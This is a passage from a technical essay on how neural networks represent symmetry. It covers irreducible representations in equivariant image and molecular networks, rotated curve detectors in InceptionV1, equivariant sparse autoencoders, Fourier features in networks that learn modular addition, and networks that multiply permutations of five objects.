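A network built for only a finite set of rotations can keep ordinary activation functions by using the regular representation. Each feature then has one number per rotation, and rotating the image reorders these numbers. Weiler and Cesa point out that the choice of basis matters only because of the nonlinear steps, since the linear layers depend only on which irreps occur and how often.

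Weiler and Cesa compared 57 networks with roughly the same number of parameters on images of handwritten digits, using 12,000 for training and 50,000 for testing. When the test images were randomly rotated, they trained every network, including the ordinary one, on randomly rotated images too. ELU, in the table below, is a smooth variant of ReLU. The irrep networks also apply it, but only to their scalars.

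| Rotations built in | Features | Main nonlinearity | Error on rotated digits | Error on rotated and reflected digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | ordinary | ELU | 2.87% | 5.53% |
| 16 | regular | ELU | 0.82% | 1.93% |
| all | irreps up to frequency 3 | norm | 1.38% | 3.02% |
| all | irreps up to frequency 3 | gate | 1.01% | 2.20% |

Every equivariant network in the table beat the ordinary one, and regular features beat irreps. Adding irreps of higher frequency did not help. With norm nonlinearities, raising the frequency limit from 3 to 7 increased the error on rotated digits from 1.38 to 1.51 per cent. Weiler and Cesa attribute the success of regular features to their ability to encode any function on the group.

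These networks differ in their groups and in their mixture of irreps, so the table does not isolate the effect of the basis. Weiler and Cesa come closer in another comparison, which uses networks that respect all rotations and reflections. They replaced the irreps with a representation that contains the same irreps in the same proportions, but written in coordinates that a reflection swaps. On rotated and reflected digits, the error fell from 3.42 to 2.66 per cent with norm nonlinearities, and from 2.21 to 1.96 per cent with gates. The step that produces the final invariant output also changed, but the linear layers cannot account for the difference, because a change of basis does not affect what they can compute.

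Building too much symmetry into a network reduces its accuracy. On upright digits, a network invariant to 16 rotations and reflections had an error rate of 1.68 per cent, compared with 0.91 per cent for the ordinary network, partly because it cannot distinguish a 6 from a 9. When Weiler and Cesa dropped the symmetry constraint in the last layers, the error rate fell to 0.68 per cent.

All these figures date from 2019 and come from small images. Weiler and Cesa also improved on ordinary networks for photographs of animals and vehicles, even with heavy data augmentation. Experiments on twelve thousand digits don't show whether the constraint still helps a network trained on millions of images, which may learn the symmetry from the data. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* repeats the usual argument for building in the symmetry, that it can reduce the amount of data a network needs. This benefit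 matters less when data are plentiful.

### Irreps that a network leaves idle

A network can contain an irrep without making much use of it. Lee, Galkin and Miret (2024), in *Deconstructing equivariant representations in molecular systems*, trained a small tensor-product network on QM9, a collection of about 134,000 small molecules. The network had to predict atomization energy, the energy needed to separate a molecule into its atoms. Lee and colleagues varied the list of degrees in its layers:

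| Degrees l in the network | Copies of each | Passes through the data | Test error (eV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 32 | 100 | 0.12 |
| 0 to 4 | 16 | 30 | 1.24 |
| 0 to 6 | 16 | 30 | 0.73 |
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 16 | 30 | 0.52 |
| 0 to 4 | 16 | 100 | 0.22 |
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 16 | 100 | 0.01 |

Removing the vectors and degree-two tensors from the network with degrees 0 to 6 lowered its error from 0.73 to 0.52 eV. With longer training, the network without them had the lowest error of all.

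To see what each degree contributed, Lee and colleagues projected the features of each degree onto a plane and coloured each molecule by its chemical complexity. In the network with degrees 0 to 6, the scalars formed a clear pattern, although they make up only 16 of the 784 numbers. Degrees 1, 2 and 3, which make up 240 of the numbers, formed a shapeless cloud. Lee and colleagues conclude that the network ignored these degrees during training and that they acted as noise.

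The plots alone are weak evidence that the network did not need those degrees. A vector can be useful even if it does not sort molecules by complexity, because the next layer may multiply it by another vector to give a scalar. The improvement after removal is stronger evidence. However, Lee and colleagues trained a new network each time instead of ablating the trained one, so they did not directly test whether the trained network's predictions depended on those degrees.

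Energy is also a scalar, and the network computed it from its scalar features alone. A network that predicted forces directly might use its vector features more. In slides on the same work, Lee, Galkin and Miret took a preliminary look at MACE, a larger pretrained model of materials, and found that its features of degrees 1 and 3 were largely unstructured as well.

### Rotated copies of one neuron

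InceptionV1 is an image classifier whose layers are not designed to respect rotation. The main example in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) is a set of ten InceptionV1 neurons that detect curves. Each neuron responds to curves in one orientation, and the ten orientations span the full circle. Researchers can test such a set by rotating an image that activates one neuron and checking that the others respond in turn.

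The weights that connect such neurons rotate too. The network has similar sets for edges, lines and colour contrasts. In its middle layers, rotated copies become less common, and there are many pairs of mirror-image detectors.

The symmetry is only approximate, because some sets are missing a copy and single neurons may have slightly different wiring. Olah and colleagues checked their interpretation by training another network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. Its accuracy was very poor, but it learned counterparts of several of InceptionV1's rotated sets, including the curve detectors.

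To find the irreps, suppose for simpler arithmetic that there are eight curve detectors, 45 degrees apart, with activations a₀ to a₇. Turning the image by 45 degrees moves each activation to the next neuron. This is the same shift as on the clock, with eight places instead of twelve, so the eight activations form the regular representation of C₈. They split in the same way:

- The sum of all eight is a line that rotation leaves alone. It measures how strongly the image contains a curve of any orientation.
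- The alternating sum a₀ − a₁ + a₂ − … is a line that changes sign at each turn of 45 degrees.
- Three planes, for k = 1, 2 and 3, turn by 45, 90 and 135 degrees.

The dimensions add up to 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8. The real set of ten has a fourth plane, so its dimensions add up to 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 10.

In the k = 1 plane, each neuron contributes an arrow in its own direction, scaled by its activation, and the angle of the sum gives the orientation of the curve. The k = 2 plane cannot distinguish a curve from the same curve rotated by half a turn. Line detectors cannot detect a half turn at all, because it leaves a line looking the same. Four line detectors at 45-degree intervals therefore contain only the two one-dimensional subspaces and the k = 2 plane, with dimensions 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.

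The eight neuron copies and the five irreps provide two bases for the same eight-dimensional subspace. A discrete Fourier transform converts between them in either direction without losing information.

### What each basis is good for

The irrep basis simplifies the weights and allows each irrep to be studied separately. An equivariant linear map from the eight detectors to another set of eight has 8 free weights instead of 64, because each weight can depend only on the angle between the two neurons it connects. In the irrep basis, the same map has one weight for each line and two for each plane, one for scaling and one for rotation, which again gives 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8.

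We can apply this to a circuit described by Olah and colleagues, who selected four curve detectors, 90 degrees apart, from each of two layers. Each later detector receives positive weights from the earlier detector of the same orientation and negative weights from the opposite one. If we idealise these weights as +1 and −1, and assume the detectors at right angles contribute nothing, the circuit computes aⱼ − aⱼ₊₂. Moving every activation two places does not change the sum or the alternating sum of the four activations, so the circuit cancels both. The same move reverses an arrow in the k = 1 plane, so the circuit doubles it. The idealised circuit therefore passes on only the orientation, which is harder to see from the 16 separate weights.

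The copies are the better basis for ReLU. If the eight detectors carry a pure k = 1 wave, with values 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71, 0 and 0.71, ReLU sets the three negative values to zero. The Fourier transform of the result has four irreps instead of one: a constant of 0.30, a k = 1 wave of height 0.5, a k = 2 wave of height 0.25 and a small alternating part of −0.05. A researcher who studied only the k = 1 plane would miss half of what the next layer receives, and any use that layer makes of the new k = 2 wave.

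However, ReLU can produce a k = 2 wave from a k = 1 wave but not the reverse, because a pattern that repeats after half a turn still does so after ReLU is applied. Gibson and colleagues prove more generally that a nonzero equivariant piecewise linear map can lead from one irrep to another only if every group element that leaves every vector in the first unchanged also leaves every vector in the second unchanged. They describe the result as a flow from low frequencies to higher ones, like the overtones of a guitar string.

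These facts limit what can count as a separate unit in such a network. Equivariant linear layers mix copies but not different irreps, and ReLU then mixes the irreps within each copy. The spaces that both steps preserve consist of the patterns that repeat after a turn of 45, 90, 180 or 360 degrees, with 1, 2, 4 and 8 dimensions. Each lies inside the next, so they do not divide the eight dimensions into independent parts. For the curve detectors, the natural unit is the whole set, and a researcher can choose the basis that suits the step under study. Nonlinearities based on gates or norms keep single irreps intact, so the case for treating irreps as units is much stronger in networks that use them.

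The theorem about ReLU may also explain why InceptionV1 has rotated copies. For its layers to respect rotations by a fixed angle while applying an activation function to each neuron, those rotations must permute the neurons. The trained network respects rotation only approximately, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

### Sparse autoencoders for rotated images

Finding sets of copies by hand is slow, and a layer may spread a feature over many neurons. Sparse autoencoders can find such features, but if a network's activations change when an image is rotated, a standard autoencoder needs a separate direction for the same shape in each orientation.

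In *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Ege Erdogan and Ana Lucic divide the work in two. They choose one orientation of each image as the standard one. They then train an autoencoder to produce nearly the same coefficients for every orientation of an image, and to reconstruct the activations of the standard one. Separately, they train a matrix M to track the rotation by minimising

‖ψ(gᵖx) − Mᵖψ(x)‖²,

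where ψ(x) is the activation vector for the image x, g is a turn of 90 degrees and p is the number of turns. A second matrix handles reflections. An earlier version of the work, *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, reported that a single matrix could account for rotation in networks trained on synthetic images. The later version adds pretrained networks and photographs of galaxies and blood cells.

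The table gives the share of variance in the rotated images' activations that M explains and, for comparison, the share explained by assuming that rotation doesn't change the activations.

| Network and images | No change assumed | With M |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional autoencoder, simple shapes | 0.176 | 0.993 |
| Fully connected autoencoder, simple shapes | 0.668 | 0.998 |
| Pretrained vision transformer, simple shapes | 0.950 | 0.981 |
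| Pretrained galaxy network, galaxies | 0.908 | 0.942 |
| Pretrained blood-cell transformer, blood cells | 0.777 | 0.883 |

For the convolutional autoencoder, rotation changes the activations greatly, and one matrix, M, captures nearly all of the change. This linear action is informative because the same matrix has to fit thousands of images in a space of only 256 dimensions. The pretrained networks give weaker evidence of a linear action, because their activations change little under rotation and M explains only about 62 per cent of the remaining variance for the vision transformer, 48 per cent for blood cells and 37 per cent for galaxies.

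Erdogan and Lucic evaluated the autoencoders with probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the image from an autoencoder's coefficients or output. For the synthetic images, they used 180 yes-or-no questions about which of eight shapes were present, where, and in what orientation. The scores below are F1 scores (1 is perfect), averaged over three networks. The autoencoders had eight active coefficients, and the probes were limited to four.

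| Question | Standard autoencoder | Best equivariant autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Is the shape present? | 0.664 | 0.752 |
| Is it present in this orientation? | 0.551 | 0.768 |
| Is it present in this position? | 0.289 | 0.430 |

The equivariant versions did better in almost every such comparison, although a standard autoencoder four times as wide beat them on position (0.639 against 0.599) with 16 coefficients and reflections included. Part of their advantage on orientation may arise because restoring an image's original orientation requires applying M the right number of times. This uses information about the rotation that a standard autoencoder must extract from the activations.

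For galaxies and blood cells, the probes used only the coefficients, and the equivariant autoencoders again gave better features than the other autoencoders. For galaxies, probes on these features matched probes on the network's own activations. The labels there do not depend on orientation, which favours an autoencoder that discards it. In both cases, the equivariant autoencoders reconstructed the activations less accurately than standard ones, and Erdogan and Lucic therefore warn against judging features by reconstruction alone.

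Erdogan and Lucic's unit resembles a set of rotated neurons more than an irrep. It consists of a dictionary direction D and its rotated versions MD, M²D and M³D. These span up to four dimensions, which can contain a part that rotation leaves unchanged, a part that changes sign and a plane that turns by 90 degrees. They did not split M into irreps, but the calculation would be simple. Four quarter-turns restore the image, so M⁴ should be close to the identity, and the eigenvalues of M should lie near 1, −1, i and −i. Counting the eigenvalues near 1 and −1, and the pairs near i and −i, would give the multiplicity of each irrep in the layer.

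## Modular addition and its Fourier features

Modular addition allows a cleaner test than images do because its symmetry is exact and researchers can list its irreps beforehand. It adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by p, like addition on a clock with p hours. Many ordinary networks trained on this task place the numbers on circles and add them by rotation. Researchers largely agree about the circles but disagree about how the network does the adding.

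### A network that adds modulo 113

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a small transformer trained to compute a + b modulo 113. The network's input is three symbols, a, b and an equals sign. An attention layer copies information about a and b to the position of the equals sign, where a layer of 512 ReLU neurons, called the MLP, processes it. A final linear map gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score.

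There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of them and tested it on the rest. It soon memorised the training questions but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to answer nearly all the test questions correctly. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. The general method had formed gradually before the jump. Weight decay, which favours small weights during training, then removed the memorised answers.

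The method has four steps. Let w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency.

1. The embedding table turns a into the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, and does the same for b.
2. The attention layer and the MLP combine the two points using the addition formulas, cos(w(a+b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and sin(w(a+b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
3. For each candidate answer c, the final map computes cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos wc + sin(w(a+b)) sin wc. This is linear in the results of step 2, because cos wc and sin wc are fixed weights.
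4. The network does this for several frequencies at once and adds up the scores.

For example, we can add 8 hours to 9 o'clock on a clock, using the k = 1 plane. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees, the point (0, −1), and 8 is at 240 degrees, the point (−0.5, −0.87). The addition formulas give (0 − 0.87, 0.5 + 0) = (−0.87, 0.5), which is at 150 degrees, or 5 o'clock. In the readout, 5 scores cos 0° = 1, 4 and 6 score 0.87, and the opposite hour, 11, scores −1.

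In terms of group representations, the network computes ρ(9)ρ(8) = ρ(5), where each ρ is a rotation matrix. The character of a rotation by an angle θ is 2 cos θ, so the readout's score for c is half the character of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹. This score is largest when the product is the identity, which happens when c = a + b.

Schur's lemma explains why step 2 must be nonlinear. We can shift a and b independently, so the relevant group consists of pairs of shifts. The points for a and b each rotate only when their own input changes, while the point for the answer must rotate with both. These are three different irreps of the larger group, so a linear equivariant map cannot produce the third from the first two. Multiplication can, because the four products of cos wa or sin wa with cos wb or sin wb split into one plane that depends on a + b and another that depends on a − b, much as the products of two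 vectors split into irreps.

### Five frequencies and their ablation

A Fourier transform of the embedding table shows which irreps the network uses. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies have appreciable strength, and the later layers make significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The map from the MLP to the logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of these five frequencies. The remainder is less than 0.55 per cent of the map's norm.

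Nanda and colleagues projected the MLP's activations onto these ten directions. Each projection was close to a multiple of cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)), which explained 93.2 to 98.2 per cent of its variance. A weighted sum of five terms cos(w(a+b−c)) explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits over all questions and candidate answers.

These fits support the descriptive claim. Nanda and colleagues tested the computational claim by altering the trained network and measuring its loss, which is lower when the network gives the right answer a higher probability.

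| Change to the trained network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| none | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| replace 433 neurons with formulas in one frequency each | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| keep only the ten readout directions of the MLP's activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| keep only the parts of the MLP's activations that depend on a + b at the key frequencies | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| remove the ten readout directions from the MLP's activations | 5.27 |

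Removing ten of the 512 directions left the network worse than uniform guessing, which would give a loss of 4.73 with 113 possible answers. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, which suggests that the rest of the activations contribute mostly noise. Removing any one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Edits to the logits change only the final output, so the edits to the MLP's activations are better evidence about the computation. Four more networks, trained from different random starts, used three or four key frequencies each, and the frequencies varied between networks. Removing the key frequencies from the logits also left these networks worse than chance.

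### Why one circle is not enough

Any one of these frequencies would identify the right answer if the network could compute with perfect precision. If it used only frequency 1, the right answer would score 1 and an answer off by one would score cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.9985, a lead of only about 0.0015.

A different frequency would not increase the correct answer's lead. Because 113 is prime, changing the frequency only rearranges the numbers around the circle, so the only difference is which wrong answers are closest. At frequency 14, they are the answers that are off by 8, since 14 × 8 = 112, which is one less than 113.

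Combining frequencies helps because the wrong answers that score close to the right one differ between frequencies. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. If all five key frequencies have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answers, those off by 16, score about 2.6. To reach the trained network's loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, a network with one frequency would have to multiply its scores by roughly 10,000, while a network with five equally weighted frequencies would need a factor of about 7. Weight decay penalises the large weights that the single-frequency network would need.

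On a 12-hour clock, exact cosets can also identify the right hour. The k = 4 plane gives an hour's remainder after division by 3, and the k = 3 plane gives its remainder after division by 4. For example, only 5 o'clock has remainders 2 and 1, respectively. This is an instance of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which the remainders for divisors with no common factor determine the remainder for their product. With these two planes, the right hour scores 2 and the next-highest score is 1, a lead of 1 compared with only 0.13 in the k = 1 plane.

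The numbers modulo 113 have no such cosets, because a group of prime size has no subgroups except the identity and the whole group. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles. With modulus 67 and frequency 11, for example, adding 6 moves a number 66/67 of the way around the circle, so 0, 6, 12 and 18 are neighbours. A ReLU neuron with this frequency is active on an arc of the circle, so it responds to a run of numbers spaced six apart. Each frequency narrows the answer down to one approximate coset, and the approximate cosets for several frequencies have only one number in common. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

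They also prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, four random frequencies modulo 113 give at least a 50% chance that the correct answer's score exceeds every other score by a tenth of its own value. For a modulus ten times as large, six are enough. In trained networks, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve, except in MLPs with one hidden layer and no trained embedding table, which learn every available frequency. Adding a trained embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

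Any arc of any circle counts as an approximate coset, so a neuron whose input is a wave of one frequency must be active on an approximate coset. The more informative findings are that each neuron has one frequency and that a few frequencies are enough. Both fit the view that irreps are the units. At modulus 66, which has several divisors, the networks also favoured frequencies with exact cosets.

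### Clocks, pizzas and numerical integration

The network still has to combine a and b at each frequency. According to Nanda and colleagues, attention does part of the multiplication. Two of the four attention heads copy sines and cosines of a and b, and their attention weights are also waves in a and b, so the heads multiply the two sets of waves together. Nanda and colleagues checked the MLP's output for every question but did not explain how ReLU neurons produce it.

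Other networks manage without this kind of attention. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the method above the Clock and describe another, the Pizza, in transformers that add modulo 59. They fixed the attention in these transformers so that it gives a and b equal weight. The average of two points on a circle is the midpoint between them,

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

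All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine the line. It does this by doubling the midpoint's angle, which requires no multiplication of a by b. The resulting score is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c)).

The first factor is a weakness. On a clock, 3 and 9 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 12 and 10, so the midpoint on this circle can't be used to distinguish the two sums.

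Zhong and colleagues tested the two formulas on a network with fixed attention by keeping only one circle of its embedding. The Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the logits, and the Clock formula explained 75 per cent. With three circles, the same network answered 91.4 per cent of questions correctly, while a network with ordinary attention answered all of them correctly.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how the MLP doubles the angle. Let s = w(a+b)/2 be the midpoint's angle. Each neuron has a preferred angle φ and is active when the midpoint lies on that side of the circle. Its output weights form a wave in c with twice that angle, 2φ. If the preferred angles are spread evenly, the sum over neurons approximates an integral over the whole circle,

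∫ ReLU[cos(s − φ)] cos(wc − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − wc),

and 2s − wc is w(a+b−c). Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle of the area under the curve. As with the curve detectors in InceptionV1, ReLU adds a k = 2 wave to the k = 1 wave, and here the output weights select it and cancel the rest.

In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum differed from the integral by 3 to 5 per cent. They trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them each neuron's input and output had the same main frequency. In those 100 networks, the error was below 10 per cent for 82 per cent of the frequencies used. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found the same doubled angles in networks with no attention layer. They proved that evenly spread angles cancel the errors of individual neurons, as in a majority vote.

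Yip and colleagues also explained why the complete logits of their Pizza networks fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. Most neurons also have a weaker second frequency, twice their main one. This second frequency favours the right answer most strongly when a and b are opposite each other, which is where the Pizza algorithm fails.

### One algorithm or two

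In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue that the supposed Clocks and Pizzas use the same algorithm. For every pair of numbers a and b, they examined the inputs, before ReLU, to all the neurons of one frequency together. Each neuron's input is roughly a wave in a plus a wave in b. If the two waves in each neuron have the same phase, the inputs to the whole group lie in a plane and fill a disc, as the Pizza's sums of two points on a circle do. If the phases are independent, the inputs form a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface in four dimensions that represents a and b separately.

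Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied this analysis to two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one Clock and one Pizza. In both, two dimensions contained more than 99 per cent of the variance, so the supposed Clock also formed a disc. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. An MLP that received the concatenated vectors for a and b formed the torus instead. The disc is a linear projection of the torus, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose that all these networks compute the same map, from the torus of pairs (a, b) to the circle of sums, in different ways.

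Networks with learned and fixed attention still differ on average on the measures that Zhong and colleagues designed to separate Clocks from Pizzas, although these measures misclassify some individual networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a few neurons in the learned-attention networks that respond directly to a + b, and concluded that attention acts as a weak nonlinear step in those networks. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still uses the older account and describes the network of Nanda and colleagues as a Clock.

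In all these accounts, each frequency has its own plane, and the computation ends with the same cosine of w(a+b−c), sometimes scaled by the Pizza's extra factor. For the question of units, this agreement matters more than the algorithm's label. The accounts differ over how nonlinear steps combine the planes for a and b. That depends on the neurons and attention heads, and the list of irreps does not determine it.

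### Whether the result should surprise anyone

The task may make Fourier features almost inevitable. *Short Remark on the (subjective) mathematical ‘naturalness’ of the Nanda—Lieberum addition modulo* points out that the network receives a and b in one-hot form rather than as quantities. Each input is a function on the group, written as a list of 113 entries with a single 1 in the position for that number. The desired output is a list with its 1 at a + b, which is the convolution of the two input lists. The Fourier transform is essentially the only change of basis that turns every convolution into separate multiplications, one per frequency, so the Fourier basis is the natural one for this task.

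This objection is right that when a task consists of a group's own addition table, success with the group's irreps is little evidence about tasks without such a table. But it doesn't explain why the transformers used only three to five frequencies, when an exact convolution of one-hot lists needs every frequency. It also doesn't explain why the network moved on from a memorised table, which it learned first and which also fits the training data. The one-hot form also hides the order of the numbers, so the network can only infer from the sums that 57 follows 56. Language models receive their words in one-hot form too, so the format isn't peculiar to this task.

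Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, kept the architecture but changed the group to the numbers 1 to 112 under multiplication modulo 113. Each of these numbers is a power of 3 modulo 113, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents modulo 112. Earlier researchers had kept the numbers in their usual order and found all frequencies in such networks. When Nguyen ordered the numbers by exponent, the embedding had only four strong frequencies (2, 8, 47 and 56). In this order, 496 of the 512 neurons had more than 85 per cent of their strength at one frequency, compared with none in the usual order.

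Frequency 56 is half of 112, so its wave alternates between +1 and −1. It needs only one direction, which separates the squares modulo 113 from the other numbers, while each of the other three frequencies needs a plane. The irrep view predicts both cases because the group determines how many dimensions each frequency needs. Nguyen reports no ablations, so this result is evidence for the descriptive claim rather than the computational one.

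Circular embeddings are also less common than the best-known examples suggest. Zhong and colleagues called an embedding circular if its four largest principal components were almost pure waves. Among their transformers with perfect accuracy, only 34 per cent of those with one layer met this standard, and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. The standard is strict, because a component that mixes two frequencies fails even if the embedding uses few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues later found that single waves fit the first-layer neurons of the same architectures well, so many of the embeddings that failed may be mixtures. But some embeddings looked like a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

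### A plane, a direction or a neuron

One could describe the network of Nanda and colleagues as ten separate readout directions, each carrying a sine or a cosine. But the axes within each plane are arbitrary, and the effect of removing one depends on which axes were chosen. On the clock, removing the sine from the k = 1 plane makes 5 o'clock and 7 o'clock indistinguishable, since both have a cosine of −0.87. Removing a different axis would merge different hours. Removing the whole plane takes away everything that frequency contributes, whichever axes were chosen.

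The MLP's activations contain cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) as linear projections, and the final layer reads them with a linear map. This is compatible with features being linear, but it counts against the one-dimensional form of the linear representation hypothesis because the two projections together form a single feature.

Single neurons are a poor unit for a different reason. Most of them do fit the division into irreps, since 433 of the 512 mainly follow one frequency. But 44 neurons share frequency 14, and if they work as Yip and colleagues describe, each supplies one rectangle in a sum that approximates an integral. Losing one rectangle should make the sum slightly less accurate without changing what it computes. The plane, by contrast, has the definite role of holding an angle that advances by a fixed amount whenever a or b increases by 1.

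The planes are not fully independent, though. The neurons that Yip and colleagues examined link each frequency to its double, so one neuron can affect two planes. The network also needs several planes to choose an answer reliably. It therefore stores a number as several angles, and no single irrep represents the number well enough to be used alone.

Modular addition cannot show that irreps, rather than frequencies, are the right general concept. Over the complex numbers, every irrep of a cyclic group is one-dimensional and assigns each element a complex number of length 1. Treating complex phases as the units of features therefore leads to the same predictions as treating irreps as the units.

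Addition is also commutative, and the Pizza algorithm relies on this because averaging a and b discards their order. Results from these networks also can't show whether irreps or cosets are the better explanation, because in a cyclic group the cosets of any subgroup are the sets of elements that some irrep maps to the same matrix. A stronger test needs a noncommutative group, such as the permutations of five objects, whose irreps have up to six dimensions even over the complex numbers.

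## Networks that multiply permutations: irreps, cosets or both

The 120 permutations of five objects form a group called S₅, where order matters, unlike in modular addition. Three teams have reverse-engineered the same kind of small network trained to multiply these permutations. The first concluded that the network multiplies irrep matrices. The second concluded that it detects cosets and multiplies no matrices. The third found a formula that accounts for both sets of observations in about half of the trained networks.

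### Multiplication by matrices

Let ab be the permutation that applies b first and then a. The network receives a and b in one-hot form and gives a score to each of the 120 candidate answers c. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that it works in three steps, using one or more irreps ρ:

1. The embedding tables turn a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The ReLU neurons multiply the matrices, which gives ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
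3. The output map multiplies the result by ρ(c)⁻¹ and takes the trace, so the score of c is the character χ(abc⁻¹).

For a cyclic group, these steps are the Clock algorithm for modular addition. The right answer, c = ab, gets the highest score, and no other candidate ties with it if the irrep is faithful.

The scores are easy to work out for the standard irrep, which has four dimensions. A permutation shuffles a list of five numbers by a 5-by-5 matrix of zeros and ones, whose trace is the number of objects that stay in place. The invariant line of lists with equal entries contributes 1 to the trace, so the standard character is the trace minus 1. For abc⁻¹, this is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus 1. The right answer, c = ab, scores 4, a candidate that differs from it by one swap scores 2, and a candidate that sends no object to the same place as ab scores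 −1.

S₅ also has a one-dimensional irrep called the sign, which is +1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the others. Alone, the sign can only narrow 120 candidates down to 60, but it helps the standard irrep separate the right answer from the ten closest wrong ones. Each of those is one swap away from the right answer, so it has the opposite sign. Adding half the sign character to the standard character increases the right answer's lead from 2 to 3.

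### Two irreps in one network

The main network of Chughtai and colleagues has a separate embedding table for each input, one layer of 128 ReLU neurons and an output map. They trained it on 40 per cent of the 14,400 possible input pairs. Its scores correlated at 0.767 with the standard character, 0.509 with the sign character and zero with the characters of the other irreps. Characters of different irreps are orthogonal, so the squared correlations can be added, and the standard and sign characters together explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the scores.

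The embeddings were just as selective, with nearly all of each table's contents lying in 17 of the 120 available dimensions. Sixteen of these belong to the standard irrep's block and one to the sign irrep. Of the neurons, 119 corresponded to the standard irrep, 7 corresponded to the sign irrep, and 2 were never active.

Among the standard neurons, only 11.3 per cent of the variance came from the entries of ρ(ab). Most of the rest came from ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately. Removing the larger ρ(a) and ρ(b) parts did not change the network's loss, but removing the ρ(ab) part ruined its performance.

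| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| none | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| replace the neurons' activations with the entries of ρ(ab) | 7.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| remove the sign part of ρ(ab) | 9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| remove the standard part of ρ(ab) | 7.55 |

Guessing uniformly among 120 answers would give a loss of 4.79. Removing the sign irrep has only a small effect, which fits the fact that the standard irrep can identify the right answer without it.

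Chughtai and colleagues then trained ordinary networks and transformers on seven groups: two cyclic groups, two dihedral groups (the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon), S₅, S₆ and the 60 even permutations in S₅. In every case, a few irreps explained an average of more than 93 per cent of the variance in the embeddings and the output map over four training runs.

The irreps a network learned depended on its random seed. Across 50 seeds on S₅, most networks learned two irreps, typically the sign and the standard irrep, but some learned more. The other four-dimensional irrep and the two five-dimensional ones appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Transformers learned fewer irreps than the simpler networks, although they have more parameters.

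Dimension does not explain these preferences. The second four-dimensional irrep, which multiplies the standard matrices by the permutation's sign, separates the answers better than the standard one. Its character for a single swap is −2 instead of 2, so the right answer leads by 3 instead of 2. But networks learned it less often, and Chughtai and colleagues could not explain why.

### Following one object

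Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. They looked at each neuron's input before ReLU, which is a sum L(a) + R(b). L and R each took only a few distinct values across all 120 permutations, and permutations with the same value formed cosets.

In a group where the order of multiplication matters, a subgroup has two kinds of coset, left and right, formed by multiplying it by an element on that side. For example, 24 permutations of five objects leave the object in place 5 where it is, and the left cosets of this subgroup sort permutations by where they send that object. The 24 permutations that leave the object in place 1 where it is form another subgroup, whose right cosets sort permutations by which place the object that ends up in place 1 came from.

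One of the neurons described by Stander and colleagues combines the two:

| Place k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L(a), if a moves the object in place k to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| R(b), if b moves the object in place 5 to place k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose b moves the object from place 5 to place 2, so R(b) = −2. If a then moves the object in place 2 to place 1, L(a) = 2 and the sum is zero. This happens exactly when ab moves the object from place 5 to place 1. If a instead keeps the object in place 1 where it is, L(a) = 4, the sum is 2 and the neuron is active.

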